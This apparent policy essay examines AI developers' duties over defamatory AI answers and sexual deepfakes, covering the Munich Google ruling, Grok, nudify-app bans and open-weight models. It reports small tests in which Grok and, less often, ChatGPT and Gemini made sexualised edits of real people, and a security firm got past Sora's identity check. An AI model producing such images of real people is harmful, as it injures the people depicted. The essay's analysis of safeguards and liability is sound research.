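Until someone complains, a developer can't know which of its billions of answers defames someone. After a complaint, it knows what to look for, and only it can change the system. The Munich judges were willing to consider that a company need not check an overview until somebody complains. But they held that it must then compare the overview with its sources, even if the error isn't obvious.

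Google had not done so. The publishers' lawyers wrote on 2 February, and Google replied that it couldn't process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form. Eight days later a search still produced much the same accusations, and two weeks after that Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with a dubious company, so Google's system could evidently produce a correct answer.

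The main argument against such a duty is that complaints can be false or only partly right. The US securities regulator accused Sergii Grybniak of fraud over a sale of crypto tokens. A court found that he had failed to register the sale but didn't decide the fraud claims, and he settled without admitting anything. He is suing Google and X over AI output that attributed a finding of fraud to a federal court, and he says the output continued after he complained. According to a Volokh Conspiracy post on his suits, that attribution was apparently wrong, but it was true that the regulator thought he had committed fraud.

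Someone has to read the court papers to correct an answer like that. Removing all mention of the case takes less work, although investors might want to know about it. Grünecker warns that liability could encourage overly restrictive moderation. In *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says*, Manic (2026) expects AI search tools to stop naming businesses they might confuse with others.

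A duty to check sources would avoid much of this problem, because the company would only have to check whether a source supports the accusation, and remove the accusation if none does, rather than decide whether the person is guilty. That would have been enough for Holmen, Wolf River and the Munich publishers. If the source itself is false, the person can pursue whoever published it. A politician couldn't use this duty to hide a real conviction, because the court record would support the chatbot's answer.

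Adams's ruling gives American companies a reason to act on complaints, but Starbuck had to keep records of his warnings and then sue. A complaint also can't correct the copies of an open-weight model that people run on their own computers.

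## What should AI developers do for the people their systems depict?

Holmen and the Munich publishers could complain about a particular answer, but most people shown in a sexual deepfake hear about it late or never. Their protection therefore depends largely on what the developer does before anyone complains. People disagree about how much a developer owes to someone it has never dealt with.

### Four views of the developer's responsibility

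xAI puts the responsibility on the user. The company says that its image tool has "rigorous protections" against sexualised pictures of real people, and it has begun suing users whom it accuses of evading them, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). On this view, an image generator is like a camera or a photo editor. The man who asks for the picture knows who the woman is and that she didn't agree, while the company knows neither. AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X* complains that X similarly blamed its users' prompts after the January scandal.

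The lawyers suing xAI compare it to a car maker, which owes reasonable care to people in other cars as well as to its own customers. On this view, a developer must expect common kinds of misuse and take sensible precautions, but needn't be responsible for everything a user does. CADE reports that the IWF, a child-protection charity, wants companies to assess image generators and add safeguards before releasing them.

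Others argue that a company acts as a publisher when it makes a picture and posts it from its own account. A magazine can't escape a lawsuit by pointing out that a reader suggested the picture. The Munich judges reasoned this way when they treated Google's AI Overview as Google's own statement. The argument is strong for pictures that Grok posted on X, but it doesn't cover a picture that only the customer sees.

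The remaining view is that those who profit should share the cost even if they did nothing wrong. Roger Traynor, a California judge, made the classic case for it in 1944, after a Coca-Cola bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. He argued that an injury can ruin the person who suffers it, but the manufacturer can insure against it and spread the cost over its customers. A levy on AI images would apply the same idea.

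The choice makes a practical difference to the person shown:

| What happened | Only the user is responsible | Developer owes reasonable care | Company is the publisher | Those who profit share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok posts a sexualised picture of her at a user's request | User pays | User pays, and xAI too if sensible safeguards would have stopped it | User and xAI pay | User and xAI pay |
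| A user defeats strong safeguards and keeps the picture private | User pays | User pays | User pays | User and developer pay |
| A colleague uses a nudify app built on an open-weight model | Colleague pays | Colleague and app operator pay, and possibly the model's developer | App operator pays only if it posts the picture | Colleague and app operator pay, and the developer if it earns money from the model |

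### Where they part

Developers can now foresee that people will use their systems to make sexual edits. The University of Strathclyde's *EU regulation of AI deepfakes* reports that Guido Noto La Diega, a law professor, advised on the legality of features that predictably sexualise minors. But foreseeability alone doesn't settle what developers owe the people depicted. Camera makers also know that some customers will photograph people in secret, and few of us would make them compensate the victims.

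Control is a better way to distinguish image generators from cameras. A company that runs its own image generator receives the photo and the request, and can check the finished picture before anybody sees it, while a camera maker can't. This seems the best reason to expect more of such a company than of a camera maker, but it applies much less to a company that has given its model away.

The cost of safeguards is also in dispute. xAI argued in court that Minnesota's fines would force it to moderate more heavily and lose revenue and users, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). But its restrictions in January sharply cut the share of Grok pictures showing people in minimal attire. A developer can probably prevent much of the abuse with little loss of revenue or users. Preventing the rest would lose it more, because a filter strict enough to catch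 every sexual edit will also refuse some swimwear catalogues and medical illustrations.

Wrongful refusals also restrict free expression. A levy wouldn't stop anyone from making a picture, though it would slightly raise the price of satire along with everything else. Holding only the user responsible restricts lawful users least, but it leaves the person depicted with a claim against someone who often has no money or can't be identified.

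### Duties before a picture exists

A duty of care is useful only if an outsider can check whether a company has met it. Several possible duties would apply before anyone makes a picture.

Developers should clean their training data. In 2023 Stanford researchers confirmed that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image models, included links to more than 1,000 child abuse images. The list's maintainers withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024. That year companies including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI promised to remove abuse images from training data and to keep pictures of children separate from adult sexual material.

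Removing adult nudity from a model's training data makes the model worse at producing nudes of anyone, but users may object. Stability AI filtered out most nudity for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, then loosened the filter for the next version about two weeks later, after users complained that the model drew people badly.

**Developers should refuse sexual edits of real people.** Most large developers forbid these edits, but their models vary widely in how often they refuse. Reuters reporters gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January 2026 and 29 of 43 about two weeks later. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or similar requests.

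The test was small, and a request that mentions the lack of consent should be easy to refuse. A month earlier, WIRED had used plainly worded requests to get both ChatGPT and Gemini to put clothed women in bikinis. No developer appears to publish a regular count of how often its tool refuses sexual edits of real people, so outsiders depend on occasional tests like these.

A high refusal rate may not stop a persistent user. Suppose a tool refuses 99% of such requests and each attempt is independent. A man who tries 100 different wordings has a 63% chance of getting at least one picture. If the company closes his account after ten attempts, his chance falls to about 10%, unless he opens another account. Developers therefore need to act on repeated attempts as well as on each request.

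**Developers should require consent to use a person's likeness.** A company can't tell from a photo whether the person in it agreed. OpenAI's Sora video app, launched in September 2025, let people register their own face and decide who could use it. They could also see and remove videos of themselves, including drafts that other users hadn't posted. But within a day or so of the launch, the security company Reality Defender reported that its deepfakes of public figures had passed the app's identity check.

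Checks on voices are often weaker. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, examined six voice-cloning services in 2025 and found that four had no technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. Those four mostly relied on the customer ticking a box, which wouldn't stop a scammer from cloning a man's voice to ask his mother for money.

Developers should check uploads against hash lists of known child abuse images, as OpenAI and Google do. OpenAI sent the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. These checks can stop someone from feeding an existing abuse image into an AI tool, but they won't stop someone from uploading a colleague's holiday photo.

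### Duties after a picture exists

**Developers should keep logs that can identify who made an image.** xAI could hardly sue its users without records of what they asked for. Someone may learn of a picture months after it was made, when the company may have already deleted those records. In 2025 OpenAI normally deleted the abuse-monitoring logs of its software customers after 30 days. American companies that report child abuse material to NCMEC must preserve the reported material for a year, but no federal rule appears to require the same for evidence of sexual deepfakes of adults.

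A developer could help trace fake pictures without keeping every request for years, which would expose millions of people's private conversations, most of them harmless. For each picture it generates, it could store only a 32-byte perceptual hash, an account number and the time, about 48 bytes in all. Ten billion pictures a year would take up 480 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. When a woman submits a fake picture of herself, the developer could search for its hash, preserve the matching account's records and release the name only if a court orders it. A match would be only a lead, since similar pictures can have similar hashes.

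**Developers should accept requests from people without accounts.** Since 2023, when Italy's data protection regulator demanded one, OpenAI has had a form that lets anyone ask it to remove personal data from ChatGPT's answers. The form suits someone who has seen an answer, because it asks for the prompts that produced it. A woman depicted in a fake nude instead needs to be able to submit the picture's hash, ask whether the company's tool made it, and have the evidence kept while she decides what to do. Google's handling of the Munich publishers' complaint is an example of how not to run such a channel.

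Developers should tell identifiable victims what their tools made. No developer appears to have done this voluntarily, and the January class action asks a court to make xAI do it. European data protection law already imposes a comparable duty. After a data leak that creates a high risk to people, the organisation must tell them, or announce it publicly if contacting each person would take disproportionate effort. xAI could likewise notify people when Grok has edited photos they posted of themselves.

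Telling people can also do harm. A woman may learn about a picture that nobody else would ever have seen. Finding her from the photo alone would require face matching, which is itself dangerous. South Carolina Roe's father allegedly made the images of her, so a letter to the family home could have alerted him. For children, going through the police or NCMEC would be safer. For adults whose account isn't known, a company could announce what happened and let people choose whether to check if they were depicted.

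### Laws aimed at the tool

Legislators have begun to turn some of these duties into law. Texas and California passed laws covering operators of nudify services, and Minnesota was the first state to ban the tools outright, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. Molly Kelley and two other victims campaigned for the ban, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026).

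The EU's ban has applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out its wording, and *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* (Minnesota Legislature) contains the wording of Minnesota's ban. The two bans differ in ways that matter to both sides of the argument.

| | EU | Minnesota |
|---|---|---|
| What the law bans | Marketing, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent, or that makes child abuse material | Letting a user access, download or use a service to add realistic nudity to a picture of an identifiable person, doing it for the user, or advertising such a service |
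| Consent of the person shown | Makes it lawful, if explicit and given for that picture | No exception |
| Other exceptions | Tools with adequate technical safeguards | Tools that need substantial technical or artistic skill from the user |
| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $500,000 for each access, download or use |
| Can the person shown sue under it? | No, but she can complain to a national authority | Yes, for up to three times her losses, plus punitive damages and legal fees |
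| Position in early December 2026 | In force | On hold since 2 October |

The EU ban has an exception for safeguards, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. A customer ticking a box on somebody else's behalf would not meet the EU's definition of consent. An ordinary bikini picture shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity, so much of what Grok posted in January 2026 may fall outside the ban. The AI Act's exemption for purely personal use also applies, so the ban probably covers the nudify app but not the colleague who used it.

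NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten largest nudify sites were still reachable on the afternoon of the EU ban's first day, according to research for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one that appeared to be gone was governed by Estonian law. A single day is too short to judge the ban, but Lena Schilling, an Austrian member who has been a target of deepfakes, compared the ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras".

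Regulators may do better by pressing the companies that nudify sites depend on. The European Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent the spread of nudify tools. Indicator found that five of the top nudify sites in its sample used services from Cloudflare, which helps websites run, and that users could log in to six of the ten with a Google account. Meta already blocks searches for "nudify" and is suing a company that advertised such tools, but AlgorithmWatch cites research by Indicator showing that the problem persists.

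Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create an intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask somebody else to create one, even if nobody shares it. The British government is also legislating against nudification tools and bringing AI chatbots under regulation, according to Digital Watch, and The Next Web reported that it planned a ban on the tools by the end of the year. Ministers have also proposed letting approved companies and charities test whether a model can produce child abuse images, which would otherwise be a crime even for a safety tester. This would make it much easier to meet the IWF's demand for checks before release.

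### Are the bans too broad?

In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) argues against Minnesota's law by comparing it with an older one. In 2020 the state's Supreme Court upheld a law against sharing private sexual images, partly because it applied only to people who shared them intentionally and without consent. That law also had seven exemptions, including ones for journalism, medical treatment and education. He points out that the new law has neither limit. Read literally, it could cost a company $500,000 if a woman used its tool to make a nude image of herself.

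The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, thought some of the wording of Minnesota's anti-nudification law went too far. The US Justice Department backed xAI's objection to the law, arguing that it goes much further than federal laws and could stifle AI. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) also reports that xAI told the court it would suspend features for Minnesota users out of concern about fines, which would affect lawful users too.

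Minnesota calls its law narrowly tailored, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban* (2026). The law covers only pictures realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe, which excludes cartoons and obvious caricatures. Judge Donovan Frank, who refused to block the law on 4 September, accepted that the state had a reason to act against the tool. He noted that the state didn't think it enough to pursue users once the pictures were online, in a passage quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (2026).

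Frank refused to block the law mainly because xAI had waited to sue until three days before it took effect, had not shown irreparable harm, and had less at stake than the people in the pictures. He did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. The federal appeals court put the law on hold on 2 October in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Neither order gives much indication of who will win.

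Masnick's objection about consent seems right, and legislators could meet it with one sentence, as the EU did. It is harder to decide whether a company should pay when it took reasonable care. Minnesota's law applies regardless of what the company knew or intended, and Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects the appeal to help settle what state of mind an AI company must have before it is liable. Liability without fault spares victims from having to prove what happened inside the company. But at $500,000 a picture, 100 pictures that got past a good filter could cost $50 million, and a company facing that risk may refuse every photo of a person. A defence for companies that can show effective, tested safeguards would keep most of the pressure on careless companies.

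### When the developer gives the model away

Refusals and logs depend on the developer running the model. With an open-weight model, users can remove the refusals, and the developer has no requests to log, no accounts to close and no way to tell a victim that a picture exists.

People can also train such a model on a particular person's face. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute counted nearly 35,000 downloadable add-on files for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times, and 96% of the files targeted women. Making a file took as few as 20 photos and about 15 minutes on a home computer.

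Most of a developer's remaining duties fall before release. The developer can clean the training data, test whether the model makes nudes from ordinary photos, and check how easily a little extra training restores an ability it removed. If the model does badly on these tests, the developer can release it without the photo-editing function or keep the model on its own servers. It can also build a watermark into the model, though users may strip it out. These steps can prevent a new release from making the fakes more realistic or easier to produce, but existing nudify apps can keep using older models.

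Distributors still have some control. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models, also hosts Spaces, small apps that let visitors use a model in their browser. The company prohibits sexual images made without consent. But only 3% of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited moderated their own output, according to The Next Web. Paul Bouchaud, who led the research, told WIRED that most of the Spaces tested could make such images and that people were using them to do so.

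The Next Web criticizes bans on nudify apps because banning one app leaves the model behind it online. That is a fair criticism of laws that target only named apps, but a site that runs a model for its visitors can do nearly everything a developer can. It can keep logs, close accounts and require each Space to filter its output. The EU's ban may reach these Spaces, because the AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited ones. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model file that nobody has built into an app.

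Minnesota's law covers downloads, but a site offering only model files could claim the law's exemption for technical skill by arguing that running the files takes such skill. That argument is doubtful, because the exemption concerns skill in shaping the picture, and someone who has installed a model may need only to type a request.

Sites that distribute downloadable model files can at least refuse add-ons trained on real people without their consent, act on complaints from people without accounts, and keep records of who uploaded what. Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. Users then reposted thousands of them on Hugging Face, which suggests that distributors would need to share lists of banned files, much as platforms share hashes of pictures. Users could evade these lists by changing a model slightly, so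 sites would also have to check names, sample pictures and what the model produces.
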